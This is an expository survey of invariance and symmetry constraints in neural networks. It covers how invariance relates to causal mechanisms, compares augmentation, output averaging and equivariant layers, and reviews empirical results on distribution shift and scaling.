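# Invariance and symmetry constraints in neural networks: learning causal relations that hold under distribution shift

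## What invariance means and how it might separate causes from coincidences

An invariance constraint requires some part of what a neural network computes to stay the same when the input changes in a chosen way, or when the data come from another place or time. Most of the interest in these constraints comes from networks that predict very well on data resembling their training data but do badly elsewhere, because they use relations that hold only in data like the training data. Researchers hope that the relations that reflect how the world produces the label are also the ones that do not change.

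The usual example comes from a 2019 paper by Arjovsky and colleagues, and *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions* (Ilse, Tomczak and Forré, 2020) works through it in causal terms. A network is trained to name the animal in photographs of cows and camels. Most of the cows stand on green pasture and most of the camels in desert, so the background predicts the label nearly as well as the animal does. A network that relies on the background will score well on similar photographs but will call a cow on sand a camel. Real networks do fail in this way. The textbook chapter *Generalization, geometry, and causality*, from Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience, reproduces pictures of cows on beaches that trained image classifiers struggled to recognise.

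Nothing went wrong in the training itself. Ordinary training is empirical risk minimisation (ERM): pool all the examples and choose the function f with the smallest average error,

(1/n) Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

Under ERM, any feature that lowers this average is worth using, including grass. The theorems that support ERM assume that future examples come from the same distribution as the training examples, and a cow on a beach breaks that assumption. A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data the model is used on. Predicting accurately despite such a shift is called out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation.

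An environment, or domain, is a set of conditions under which data was collected, such as a hospital, a country or a year. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, gives the example of using records from ten countries to predict outcomes in all the others. A spurious correlation is a relation between a feature and the label that holds in some environments but changes or reverses in others. The goal is a predictor whose error is small even in the worst environment, whether or not that environment contributed training data. Robey, Pappas and Hassani (2021), in *Model-Based Domain Generalization*, point out that this is impossible for arbitrary environments, so success depends on what one assumes about how they differ. They distinguish covariate shift, where the mix of inputs P(X) changes, from concept shift, where the relation P(Y | X) between inputs and label changes.

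A small regression, adapted from the textbook chapter, shows the problem without any pictures. Suppose A causes Y and Y causes B, with Y = A + noise of variance 1 and B = Y + noise of variance v. The best prediction of Y from both variables is

v/(1+v) · A + 1/(1+v) · B.

If v is 0.25 in the training data, ERM puts a weight of 0.2 on the cause, A, and 0.8 on the effect, B. Its mean squared error is 0.2, against 1.0 for a predictor that uses A alone. In an environment where v is 4, the same weights give an error of 2.6, while the predictor that uses A alone still has an error of 1.0. Pooling equal amounts of data from both environments reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the best linear predictor still puts about a third of its weight on B.

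### Why causal mechanisms might stay put

A structural causal model is a set of equations, one for each variable, that gives the variable as a function of its direct causes and some noise:

Xᵢ := fᵢ(direct causes of Xᵢ, Uᵢ).

The ":=" marks a direction. An intervention replaces one of the equations, such as by fixing its variable at a constant, and leaves the others alone. A probability distribution alone does not contain this information. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, use the old example of storks, whose frequency predicts human birth rates in Europe reasonably well. Storks might bring babies, babies might attract storks, or a factor such as economic development might drive both. Data on the two variables alone cannot distinguish these cases, but importing storks would raise the birth rate only in the first.

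If nobody has recorded economic development, it is a hidden confounder, an unobserved variable that influences both the inputs and the label. Ilse and colleagues suggest that the country is a hidden confounder in the animal photographs. A picture taken in Switzerland is more likely to show both a cow and a green field, but the field does not cause the animal to be a cow. Physically moving a cow to a desert would break the connection between the animal and its background.

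Invariance methods rest on an assumption called the principle of independent causal mechanisms. A causal mechanism is the process that produces a variable from its direct causes or, in probabilistic terms, the distribution of the variable given those causes. Schölkopf and colleagues state the principle as two claims: changing one mechanism does not change any other, and knowing one gives no information about another. Invariance methods mainly use the first claim, which implies that the distribution of the label given its direct causes should stay fixed when other parts of the system change.

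Their example is weather stations in Austria and Switzerland, with altitude A and average temperature T. The two countries have different distributions of altitude, so P(A) differs, but the physics that makes high places cold is the same, so P(T | A) should be nearly equal in both. If the joint distribution is instead factored as P(T)P(A | T), both factors change between countries, because the probability of an altitude given a temperature depends on how many high places the country has. The stability of P(T | A) is therefore evidence that altitude affects temperature and not the reverse.

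The idea goes back to the economist Trygve Haavelmo in 1943, and Bühlmann gives the modern version with a proof he calls trivial. Suppose that moving between environments changes neither the equation for Y nor the distribution of its noise, and that the noise is independent of Y's direct causes. Then the distribution of Y given those causes depends only on the equation and the noise, so it is the same in every environment. The proof is sound, but its conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption, and data from observed environments cannot confirm that the assumption holds in unobserved ones.

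Photographs fit this scheme awkwardly. Ilse and colleagues note that a cow's shape is an effect of its being a cow, so a classifier that predicts species from pixels runs against the causal direction. They attribute another reading to Arjovsky and colleagues, in which the label is whatever a human annotator wrote after looking at the picture, so the pixels cause the label. Which reading is right affects whether "use the direct causes" is sensible advice for an image problem.

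### Two kinds of invariance

Two different requirements go by the name. The first concerns symmetry. A group is a set of transformations that can be composed and undone, such as the rotations of an image. Write gx for the result of applying transformation g to input x. A function f is invariant under the group if

f(gx) = f(x) for every x and every g in the group.

A function f is invariant to a transformation g, such as a rotation, if f(gx) = f(x). For example, a classifier should still label a picture of a cow "cow" after the picture is rotated. A function is equivariant if its output transforms with its input, f(gx) = g f(x), as an outline drawn around the cow should turn with the picture. A designer who knows the symmetry can build it into the network, for instance by averaging over the group of transformations.

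The equation is attractive because it covers every input, including inputs unlike anything in the training data. *A Group Theoretic Analysis of the Symmetries Underlying Base Addition* (2025) makes the strong claim that extrapolation far beyond the training distribution is possible if and only if the unknown function respects some known symmetry. If so, the difficulty is knowing which symmetry the function respects. Many useful symmetries are only approximate. *Symmetry-Informed Causal Partial Identification* (Akbar, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) allows for this by requiring only that the causal function change by at most a small ε under the transformation.

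The second requirement concerns environments. Let Φ(X) be the representation, meaning the features that a network computes from its input before the final classifier. Environment invariance requires that

P(Y | Φ(X)) is the same in every environment.

If Φ keeps the colour of the background, P(Y | Φ(X)) probably changes between environments, because green ground predicts "cow" more reliably in Switzerland than in a country where camels graze on grass. If Φ keeps the shape of the animal, P(Y | Φ(X)) is much more likely to stay the same. This condition is not enough alone, because if Φ discards everything, it only requires P(Y) to be the same everywhere, which a useless classifier can satisfy. Any method must therefore also require low error. Invariant Risk Minimization, the best-known attempt, looks for a representation on which the same classifier is optimal in every training environment.

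*Against All Likelihood* (2026) distinguishes invariance in this second sense from ordinary statistics because a probability belongs to a single distribution, while this kind of invariance is a property across several. One can check symmetry invariance on a single unlabelled picture by rotating it and seeing whether the output changes, but checking environment invariance takes labelled data from at least two environments. *Robot World Models Are Not Invariant to How the Actions Are Written* (2026) points out that a division into environments can show that some invariance exists even if the designer doesn't know the relevant group of transformations, whereas a symmetry test can only check a group that somebody has already named.

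### Transformed copies as environments

Symmetry invariance implies environment invariance when the environments are transformed copies of one labelled dataset. Suppose that, for each transformation g, one copy replaces every x with gx and keeps every label. If the representation is symmetric, so that Φ(gx) = Φ(x), then each example has the same representation and the same label in every copy, and P(Y | Φ(X)) is therefore the same in all of them. The converse does not hold. If the transformations change hue, and hue has nothing to do with the label, a representation that keeps hue also passes the environment test, even though it changes whenever the hue does.

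A transformation is useful when it scrambles a spurious feature. For example, randomising the hues of the animal photographs produces copies in which shape still goes with cows but green no longer does. Adding such copies to the training data is called data augmentation, which engineers have long used simply to get more examples out of a small dataset.

Robey and colleagues treat real environments as transformations of one underlying dataset. In their main example, the environments are hospitals that photograph tissue samples with different stains and lighting. They assume a function G(x, e) turns an underlying image x into the image hospital e would have produced, and require f(x) = f(G(x, e)) for every e. This has the form of the symmetry equation, although G need not come from a group. Their theory assumes pure covariate shift, so it covers a stain unrelated to the diagnosis but not backgrounds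 correlated with the label.

The correlated case needs a causal argument, and Ilse and colleagues supply a condition. They separate the features behind a photograph into those the environment influences, such as the colours of the landscape, and those tied to the animal, such as its shape. An augmentation simulates an intervention if transforming the finished photograph gives the same result as changing the landscape features before taking it. Group transformations meet this condition when they act on the landscape features, leave the animal features alone, and carry through consistently to the pixels. Shifting the hue of a whole photograph may fail the condition because it recolours the camel too. Ilse and colleagues admit that in practice there is usually no way to verify that the condition holds.

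*An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation* (Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues, 2025) considers the case where Y = f(X) + the influence of a hidden confounder + noise, and f is invariant under the group. The augmented data then have exactly the distribution that a soft intervention on X would produce, where a soft intervention replaces the process generating X without fixing its value. For a linear model with unlimited data, the paper proves that the estimate from augmented data is never further from the causal f than the ERM estimate, and that it is closer if and only if the transformation changes features of X that are correlated with the confounder.

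A network can satisfy a true symmetry exactly and still rely on a spurious correlation that the symmetry doesn't affect. For example, rotating every photograph of a cow is a valid augmentation, but it leaves the grass just as green, so the network can still use green grass to identify cows.

*Symmetries and Causality* (Rabel and Runge, 2026) goes further and defines a causal mechanism partly by its symmetry. A mechanism is a rule for the probabilities of a variable given its causes, together with a set of transformations of the data points that leave the rule unchanged. For example, the rule stays the same when any two individuals in an ordinary sample are swapped, or when everything in a production process with a three-step cycle is shifted by three steps. Replacing an observed system with one in which somebody has intervened is also a symmetry for the mechanisms that the intervention did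 not touch. This definition covers both kinds of invariance, but the theory is about which causal questions data can answer and does not include a method for training a network.

### Stable relations and causal relations

People often explain the appeal of invariance by analogy with physical law. One law of gravitation, with one constant, describes both a falling apple and the orbits of the planets. A rule fitted only to apples in an orchard could accurately predict how long they take to reach the ground, but it would fail on the Moon because it assumes the strength of gravity at the Earth's surface. Comparing very different settings shows which parts of a rule are local and which hold across all of them.

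The analogy is fair but limited, because a law can hold everywhere without showing what causes what. The gas law PV = nRT holds under a great many conditions. Heating a sealed vessel raises the pressure, and pushing in a piston can raise the temperature, but the same equation describes both. Bühlmann says explicitly that inferring invariance from causes is the easy direction. The reverse inference generally requires very many environments or extra assumptions about the equations and the noise.

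So a stable relation need not be causal. Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, give the example of predicting an illness from its symptoms. Measles produces a rash in much the same way from one hospital to the next, so the rash is a useful predictor even though it does not cause measles. A model restricted to causes would discard it. A relation may also look stable only because the environments are too alike. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a spurious feature can pass as invariant when the environments do not vary the right factors. For example, if all the photographs came from Austria and Switzerland, pasture could seem to be an invariant predictor of cows.

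A causal relation among the observed variables can also be unstable. Suppose fertiliser raises crop yields equally everywhere, but farmers in one region put it on their poorest soil, farmers in another put it on their best, and nobody records soil quality. The data may then show fertiliser going with low yields in the first region and high yields in the second. The average yield at fertiliser level x is f(x), the effect of the fertiliser, plus the average contribution of the soil at that level, and only f(x) is the same in both regions. Machlanski and colleagues observe that datasets rarely include all the causes of the label, so this situation is probably normal. In several tabular datasets, some of the variables that researchers had labelled as causal shift a great deal between environments.

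When the input is an image, the network must also extract the causes from pixels, because they are not given as variables. Bing, Wahl and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning*, study a favorable version of this problem, in which the environments include interventions of any strength on all the hidden causes Z of the label. They prove that the predictor with the smallest worst-case error is then unique, and that it first recovers Z from the pixels and then applies the true mechanism. However, only the combined function is unique. If one layer scrambles Z with any invertible transformation and the next layer undoes it, every prediction stays the same. A network could therefore be the ideal predictor under shift even if none of its internal features corresponded to a cause. Bing and colleagues point out that this does not matter to someone who only wants accurate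 predictions.

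## Building a known symmetry into a network

Building in a symmetry is easiest when the designer already knows what it is. Suppose rotating a microscope image never changes the diagnosis. The designer can add rotated copies to the training data, average the network's outputs over the rotations, or restrict the weights so that every allowed setting preserves the symmetry. Averaging and restricting the weights make the symmetry exact, while adding rotated copies makes it only approximate.

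### Augmentation, averaging and shared weights

Augmentation changes the training data rather than the network. Each time it uses a training example (x, y), the training program draws a random transformation g from the group and substitutes (gx, y). A network with low error on these copies must give nearly the same output for x and gx on most of the training data. But augmentation doesn't force the two outputs to be equal, and it doesn't constrain the network on inputs far from the training data. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) found that image models were less equivariant on test images than on training images, and that the gap grew on out-of-distribution images.

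Averaging works on any function f, trained or not. It replaces f with

(Rf)(x) = (1/|G|) Σ f(gx), summed over every g in the group G,

where |G| is the number of transformations. R is the Reynolds operator. Its output is always invariant: replacing x by hx only reorders the terms of the sum, because gh runs through the whole group as g does. If f is already invariant, every term equals f(x) and the average is f itself. Applying R twice therefore gives the same result as applying it once, which is the definition of a projection.

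The smallest example is a function of two numbers whose order should not matter. The group has two elements, "do nothing" and "swap". Take f(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁ + x₂. Its average over the group is

½(3x₁ + x₂) + ½(3x₂ + x₁) = 2x₁ + 2x₂.

For a linear function, averaging the outputs is the same as first multiplying the input by the average of the two transformation matrices, P = ½(I + S), where S is the swap. Every entry of P is ½. P sends (1, 1) to itself and (1, −1) to (0, 0), and every pair of numbers is a combination of those two, so P keeps the sum and discards the difference. A nonlinear function can retain more than the sum, which is why one averages the outputs and not the inputs. For example, (x₁ − x₂)² doesn't depend on the order, so averaging the outputs leaves it unchanged, but multiplying the input by P first would make it 0 for every input.

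The remaining method constrains the weights. A linear layer that turns two numbers into two numbers has four weights. If swapping the inputs must swap the outputs, the weight matrix has to have the form

| a  b |
| b  a |

which leaves two free weights, each used twice. An ordinary convolutional layer shares weights in the same way for translations, because it slides one filter across the whole image, so that shifting the image shifts the output. Group convolutions extend this to other groups. In the form given by Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Hypertoroidal Covering for Perfect Color Equivariance*, and with a single channel for simplicity, the layer computes

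(f * ψ)(a) = Σ f(b) ψ(b⁻¹a), summed over every b in G.

Here f holds one value for each group element and ψ is the learned filter. The weight linking b to a depends only on b⁻¹a, the transformation that takes b to a. Transforming the input therefore only rearranges the output values. For the swap group, the formula gives the two-weight matrix above.

In a network built to be invariant to quarter turns of an image, the first layer applies each filter in four orientations and produces four feature maps per filter. Turning the image by 90 degrees turns each map and moves it one place along the cycle of four. Later layers preserve this pattern, and summing over positions and orientations at the end gives an invariant output. Quarter turns map a square grid of pixels exactly onto itself. Other angles need interpolation, so the symmetry is only approximate.

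These methods can give different results even in simple models. In *To Augment or Not to Augment?*, Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025) show that in ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large weights), training on all the transformed copies gives the same solution as allowing only invariant weights. Averaging the outputs of a model trained without copies generally gives a different solution, and sometimes a much worse one.

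### What the constraint guarantees under shift

Suppose the true label is invariant and so is the network. Move any example from x to gx. The label is still y and the output is still f(x), so

loss(f(gx), y) = loss(f(x), y).

The invariance holds for each example separately, so the transformation can differ from one example to the next and can even depend on the label. If the deployment data differ from the training data only by group transformations of the inputs, accuracy stays exactly the same. For example, a hospital could mount its camera upside down without changing the error rate of a rotation-invariant network.

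The guarantee covers only the symmetry built into the network. If the new hospital also uses a different stain, the rotation adds no error, but the stain may add a great deal. Invariance discards only the information about which transformed version of an input the network received. It therefore removes a spurious correlation only if the spurious feature is that information, such as the direction an animal faces. It does not remove a correlation between cows and the grass behind them.

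Lawrence and colleagues prove a related result about training. Take an equivariant network and a loss that stays the same when the prediction and the label transform together. Then, for any transformation g,

loss(f(gx), gy) = loss(g f(x), gy) = loss(f(x), y).

An invariant network gives the same output for an input and its transformed copies at every setting of the weights, so the gradients are equal as well. Gradient descent from the same starting point therefore follows exactly the same path regardless of how each individual training example is oriented, so augmenting the data with transformations from the network's symmetry group achieves nothing.

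A network invariant to reflections therefore cannot learn a shortcut based on whether an object faces left or right. If every cow in the training photographs faced left and every camel faced right, the network could not use that difference to tell them apart. It also cannot use orientation when orientation is a good clue.

### When orientation is a good clue

The standard example is the handwritten digits 6 and 9. An upside-down 6 looks much like a 9, so a network that is invariant to half turns must tell them apart by small differences in handwriting, although they are easy to distinguish in the usual upright data. Lawrence and colleagues treat them as distinct digits that look similar, so the labelling rule is still symmetric but the data are not. They call this distributional symmetry breaking, meaning that an input x and its transformed version gx are not equally likely to occur.

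Their test for a preferred orientation needs no labels. They split the dataset in half, apply a random transformation to each example in one half, and train a small classifier to tell the halves apart. If the data have no preferred orientation, no classifier can beat 50% on fresh examples. If every picture is upright and the group is the four quarter turns, the best possible accuracy is 0.875. A quarter of the "rotated" half is rotated by zero degrees and looks untouched, so the best classifier misclassifies those pictures, which are an eighth of all the examples. For a group of size |G| the maximum accuracy is 1 − 1/(2|G|), and for continuous rotations it is 1.

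On MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, the classifier reached 86.9%, almost the ceiling. Datasets of three-dimensional objects turned out to be just as lopsided:

- QM9, which holds about 133,000 small organic molecules, gave 98.3%. The software that generated the molecular shapes probably aligned them by default.
- In MD17, a set of simulated molecular motions, the result varied widely between molecules.
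- OC20, which places molecules on catalyst surfaces, was strongly aligned, probably because the surfaces lie flat in one plane.
- ModelNet40, a set of 12,311 computer models of everyday objects, gave about 94%. The version most researchers use has been aligned in advance.

Augmentation lowered accuracy on ModelNet40 and, slightly, on MNIST. One would expect it to do so on all the datasets, since it discards information that the ordinary test set still contains. The figures below give accuracy in percent.

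| Training data | MNIST, original test | MNIST, rotated test | ModelNet40, original test | ModelNet40, rotated test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.8 | 40.7 | 78.1 | 16.9 |
| Rotated copies | 97.6 | 97.6 | 62.0 | 62.4 |

Augmentation therefore lost 16 points on ModelNet40 objects in their usual positions and gained 45 on rotated ones. The value of this trade-off depends on whether the deployed system will have to handle rotated objects, such as a chair lying on its side.

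The results for molecules were different. On QM7b, a smaller set of 7,211 molecules that was also strongly aligned, augmentation during training roughly halved the error in predicting the dipole moment (a vector that measures the separation of electric charge), even though the test molecules kept their original alignment. An equivariant network had an even lower error. On QM9, augmentation helped or did no significant harm for nearly every property.

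One explanation Lawrence and colleagues offer is that orientation may be recognisable without being informative about the label. To test this, they predicted the label from the orientation alone. On ModelNet40 this gave 12.5% accuracy, against 8.9% after random rotation, so orientation carries some information about the class. On QM9 it reduced the error by only a few per cent. When they aligned the QM7b molecules by their dipole moments, orientation became highly informative and, as expected, an unconstrained network beat the equivariant one.

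The other explanation is that small pieces of a molecule have less of a preferred direction than the whole. The classifier test gave 65.9% on the neighbourhoods of individual atoms in QM9, compared with 98.3% on whole molecules. A network that processes neighbourhoods can reuse what it learns about a chemical group in one orientation when the group appears in another. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't establish it as the cause of the benefit.

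### What theory predicts for lopsided data

Bryn Elesedy and Sheheryar Zaidi proved in 2021 that averaging can only help when the data are symmetric. Lawrence and colleagues restate the argument in a form that also shows where it fails. Let f* be the true invariant function, f any learned function and f̄ = Rf its average. Measure error as the mean squared distance from f*. Then

error(f) − error(f̄) = E[(f − f̄)²] − 2E[(f* − f̄)(f − f̄)].

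The first term on the right is never negative. If x and gx are equally likely, the second term is zero, because f − f̄ averages to zero over each set of transformed copies and f* − f̄ is constant there. Then f̄ is at least as good as f for any model f. If the data are asymmetric, the second term can be large enough to make f̄ worse than f.

In the two-number example, suppose the true label is x₁ + x₂ but x₂ is 0 in all the data. The rule f = x₁ then predicts perfectly, but averaging it over both orders of the inputs gives (x₁ + x₂)/2, which is half the true label on every example. Augmentation would have avoided this error, because a linear model trained on both (x₁, 0) and (0, x₁) learns x₁ + x₂, which is correct for all inputs.

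The regression theorems agree with this example. Take n training examples with d features, of which d₀ are invariant, and label noise of variance σ². If n is larger than d + 1 and there is no penalty on the weights, the expected error is

σ²d/(n − d − 1) without augmentation, and σ²d₀/(n − d₀ − 1) with it.

With 101 examples, 50 features, 10 of them invariant, and σ² = 1, the two values are 1.0 and 0.11. Augmentation always helps here, even if the data are lopsided. Averaging after training is not guaranteed to help, and its error can grow without limit as the invariant and non-invariant features become more correlated.

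Augmentation can also hurt when there are more features than examples, which is closer to the case of large neural networks. Lawrence and colleagues study a model in which some invariant features are strongly correlated with non-invariant ones. If these correlations lie in fewer directions than there are examples, augmentation increases the error in the limit of strong correlation, because it stops the model from using the non-invariant features as extra measurements of the invariant ones. But all of these errors are for test data that is lopsided in the same way as the training data. Under a shift in orientation, a model that uses the non-invariant features this way is relying on a spurious correlation.

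In many applications the symmetry is imperfect. Tan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Network Equivariance with Data Symmetry*, study networks that repair blurred or noisy images. They prove that the asymmetry of the dataset and the coarseness of the pixel grid limit how far the best possible repair function departs from exact equivariance. This gives some reason to match the strictness of the constraint to how symmetric the data are.

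### Tests on controlled shifts

One direct way to test the guarantee is to train a network on some orientations and test it on the rest. Wang (2026), in *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, did this with world models, which predict a scene's next state from its present state and an action. The tasks included pushing a block in a two-dimensional simulator and predicting the motion of three-dimensional point clouds. Wang trained the models only on orientations within a 90-degree range and tested them on a single held-out set of transitions, rotated into each of the other ranges.

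The equivariant model's error in the worst unseen range was 1.00 times its error in the familiar range. For a larger unconstrained network without augmentation, the factor was 12.7 in two dimensions and 17.2 in three (medians over five training runs). On recordings of a real robot arm, the factor was 1.000 for the equivariant model and about 11 for the unconstrained one. Wang acknowledges that the 1.00 was expected, because a short proof shows that the ratio must be 1 if the encoder and predictor are equivariant and the transformations preserve lengths in the model's internal space. Measuring it therefore mainly checks the code, and the informative result is how much the unconstrained network's error grew.

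Even that comparison slightly overstates the benefit of equivariance. With augmentation over the whole group, the unconstrained network's factor fell to between 1.06 and 1.46, which may be good enough for many purposes. An equivariant model's error can also be constant without being small. In the three-dimensional task, its squared error was about 0.43 times that of predicting no change, and it had no advantage on the training orientations.

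Colour symmetries are closer to the example of cow and camel photographs. Hues lie on a circle, so shifts in hue are rotations and form a group. Shifts in saturation and luminance do not form a group, because each has a minimum and a maximum. Earlier colour-equivariant networks treated these two as positions on an endless line and clipped values outside the valid range, which destroys information and breaks the symmetry. Yang and colleagues instead use a sine function to map a circle onto the range, so that each value between the minimum and maximum corresponds to two points on the circle. Shifts then become rotations, which are exactly reversible.

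On synthetic images of coloured shapes, a standard network had an error rate of 0% on colours like those in training, 51% when the hues shifted and 41% when the saturation shifted. Networks equivariant to the property that shifted made no errors. Luminance shifts were harder to handle. On photographs of toys, the standard network had an error rate of 8.3% in medium light, 37.7% in low light and 33.9% in bright light, compared with 5.7%, 11.1% and 24.3% for the best luminance-equivariant network. A sizeable error may remain because real lamps also change shadows and highlights, which a uniform shift in luminance doesn't capture.

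The most realistic test used Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from five hospitals with different equipment and procedures. The standard network had an error of 28.9%. Hue equivariance reduced it only to 27.5%, while saturation equivariance reduced it to 12.1%. Imposing all three symmetries gave 20.0%, worse than saturation alone. Yang and colleagues found that the uneven variation across the dataset was in saturation, and they attribute the higher error with all three symmetries to the smaller filters they used to keep the number of parameters fixed. The benefit therefore depended on choosing the right symmetry, which a designer may not know in advance and may have to learn from data.

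In Yang and colleagues' tests on shifted versions of six standard photograph collections, augmentation sometimes did better than building in the symmetry. Their table shows that on Caltech-101 with reduced saturation, a standard network trained with an augmentation recipe called AugMix had an error of 35.5%, against 40.0% for the best equivariant network. This is an exception to their claim that their network consistently did better than the alternatives. They also report that colour equivariance can reduce accuracy when the colours hardly shift.

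### Large datasets and large budgets

Many researchers suspect that built-in symmetry mainly compensates for small datasets. They usually cite Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", the view that general methods given more data and computing power eventually overtake methods with human knowledge built in. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026), a tutorial, describes a trend towards relaxing or dropping exact equivariance, particularly for molecules, and recommends more side-by-side comparisons with data augmentation.

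*Benefit of Structured Representations* (Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis, 2026) compares ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, with a version built to be equivariant to quarter turns, on nine image classification datasets of 3,300 to 262,000 images. Trained from scratch, the equivariant version was 10.3 percentage points more accurate on average with a sixth of the parameters. Its advantage shrank by 9.7 points for each tenfold increase in training data. On that trend, the two would be equally accurate at about 267,000 images. When both networks were first trained on ImageNet, a general collection of over a million photographs, the equivariant one was 2.8 points less accurate.

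The advantage when training from scratch also held under some natural shifts. It was 15.3 points for networks trained on one collection of pet images and tested on another of dog images, 2.3 for tissue images from other hospitals, and 1.5 for a second collection of scenes. However, the baseline is weak, since few people would now train an image classifier from scratch on a few thousand pictures.

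Several results complicate the usual explanation for such gains. Augmenting the original ConvNeXt's training data with quarter turns made it 7.7 points worse, so the benefit did not come simply from exposure to rotated pictures. Hölzl and colleagues got their best results by letting the final classifier weight the four orientations differently. This was 5.0 points more accurate than an invariant output, but it gives up the guarantee of invariance under rotation. The largest gain, 27.9 points, was on photographs of aircraft, which are nearly all upright, while tissue images, which have no preferred orientation, gained 1.9 points. Hölzl and colleagues also applied the test from Lawrence and colleagues and found no correlation between a dataset's symmetry and the benefit of equivariance. The network seems to have benefited mainly from a more efficient way to represent shapes, and little from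 robustness to rotation.

The case for building in symmetry is strongest in physics, because the symmetries are exact. In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) compared a standard transformer with one equivariant to rotations, translations and reflections. They trained both to predict how rigid objects move and collide, using training budgets from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. The equivariant model's loss was about half the standard transformer's at every budget, with no sign of the gap closing. Its advantage was larger when data was scarce, but data augmentation removed that extra advantage if training ran for thousands of passes over the data. Models with equal operation counts could differ tenfold in training time, so the practical gain may be smaller than a factor of two. The largest budget was about a millionth of what the largest language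 models of the time used.

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, make a stronger claim, that the advantage grows with scale. Their networks predict the energy of a molecule, which is invariant under rotation, and the forces on its atoms, which are equivariant. Using up to 34 million training examples, they fitted the loss to a power law in computing power C,

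loss ≈ F · C^(−γ).

The exponent γ was 0.14 for an unconstrained network and 0.17, 0.26 and 0.40 for three equivariant designs of increasing geometric detail. Ten times the computing power would therefore cut the loss by about 28% for the unconstrained network and 60% for the best equivariant one. Adding a training loss on rotated copies did not improve the unconstrained network's exponent, and neither did averaging its outputs over rotations.

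Symmetry alone probably doesn't explain these numbers. All three equivariant designs respect rotations, yet their exponents differ from one another by more than the weakest differs from the unconstrained network. The designs also differ in how many atoms each computation involves and how finely they represent direction. Brehmer and colleagues compared two models that were more alike and found statistically indistinguishable exponents.

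By contrast, Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) report in *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* that networks without built-in rotational symmetry can be faster and more accurate than constrained ones when the training sets are large. The unconstrained networks often need more passes through the data because they have to learn the symmetry as well as the chemistry. The choice of unconstrained network may explain part of the disagreement with Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, who used a plain message-passing network, in which atoms exchange information with their neighbours, because the ordinary transformers they tried were unstable at scale. Bigi and colleagues used a network with a transformer inside each atomic neighbourhood.

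They kept some symmetries, and they give a rough calculation for which ones a network can learn. They assume that predictions change noticeably when an atom moves by 0.1 ångström, and count the transformed copies needed to cover the group at that resolution. Reflection through a point needs 2. Rotations of a neighbourhood 4 ångströms in radius need about 4π · 4²/0.1², or 20,000, which is feasible with a large dataset because similar neighbourhoods already appear in many orientations, so the bitter lesson may apply to rotations. It does not extend to permutations, because reordering 30 neighbouring atoms would need 30!, more than 10³², and almost every modern network therefore builds that symmetry in.

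A learned symmetry also remains inexact. *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2026) scored a range of these models on how exactly they satisfy rotational symmetry. Models with built-in equivariance scored above 0.98, most of them 1.000, while unconstrained models, including the family that Bigi and colleagues used, scored near 0.000. These scores do not measure the accuracy of the models' predictions. *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries* (2026) cites evidence that the errors from imperfect symmetry are negligible compared with the models' other errors, at least on the usual benchmarks.

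Whether built-in equivariance improves ordinary accuracy at scale is therefore unsettled, and seems to depend on the task and the competing network. This matters less when a shift only applies the group's transformations to the inputs, because averaging over those transformations can add the symmetry guarantee to a trained network. For rotations, Bigi and colleagues recommend either averaging over a grid of angles or applying a new random rotation at each step of a simulation. For quarter turns of an image, exact invariance would take four evaluations of the network instead of one, and averaging could reduce accuracy somewhat on data that favors some orientations.

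## Learning which transformations leave the label unchanged

On the Camelyon17 tissue images, building in saturation symmetry more than halved the error, while building in hue symmetry barely changed it. A designer who cannot predict such a difference may still be able to list candidate symmetries, such as rotations, reflections and colour changes, and use the training data to choose among them. However, the data may not contain the evidence needed to choose. If every training photograph is upright, the data do not show whether rotating a photograph would change its label.

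In *Neural Networks for Learning Counterfactual G-Invariances from Single Environments*, Mouli and Ribeiro (2021) require the network, by default, to respect every symmetry on the list except those that the training data contradict. Ordinary statistics has no such default. Suppose the training data contain infinitely many copies of the sequence (A, B) with the label C, but never the sequence (B, A). The probability of C given (B, A) is then undefined, because (B, A) has probability zero, and neither more data of the same kind nor a larger network will define it.

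### Relevant and irrelevant transformations

In Mouli and Ribeiro's causal model, each example starts as a hidden canonical input, such as an upright red digit. A series of transformations then produces the observed input:

X = T(hidden input), where T combines relevant and irrelevant transformations,

Y = h(hidden input, relevant transformations, noise).

The irrelevant transformations affect X but do not appear in the equation for Y. The designer knows the list of groups but not which are irrelevant.

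Mouli and Ribeiro justify assuming symmetry by default by supposing that people who collect data vary what matters to the task and leave the rest alone, so a lack of variation is some evidence of irrelevance. This is sometimes right. The QM9 molecules that Lawrence and colleagues tested share an alignment that probably has nothing to do with chemistry. But handwritten digits are upright because people write them that way, and turning a 6 upside down makes it a 9.

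The rule can cope with the digits, because a network that is invariant to half turns has trouble separating 6 from 9, and the lost accuracy counts as a contradiction. The rule is riskier when the label would change only on inputs unlike anything in the training data. For example, a network that checks bottles for cracks on a production line might be trained only on pictures of upright bottles. By default it will treat a bottle lying on its side like any other, even if a fallen bottle should stop the line.

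### Why ordinary invariance can be too weak

The usual condition, f(gx) = f(x), applies the transformation to the finished input. In the causal model, however, an irrelevant transformation may come before a relevant one. Mouli and Ribeiro therefore require counterfactual invariance, which means that the representation must be the same as it would have been if the input had been produced with different irrelevant transformations and everything else had stayed the same. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) describes a counterfactual as what would have followed from a change, given what actually happened.

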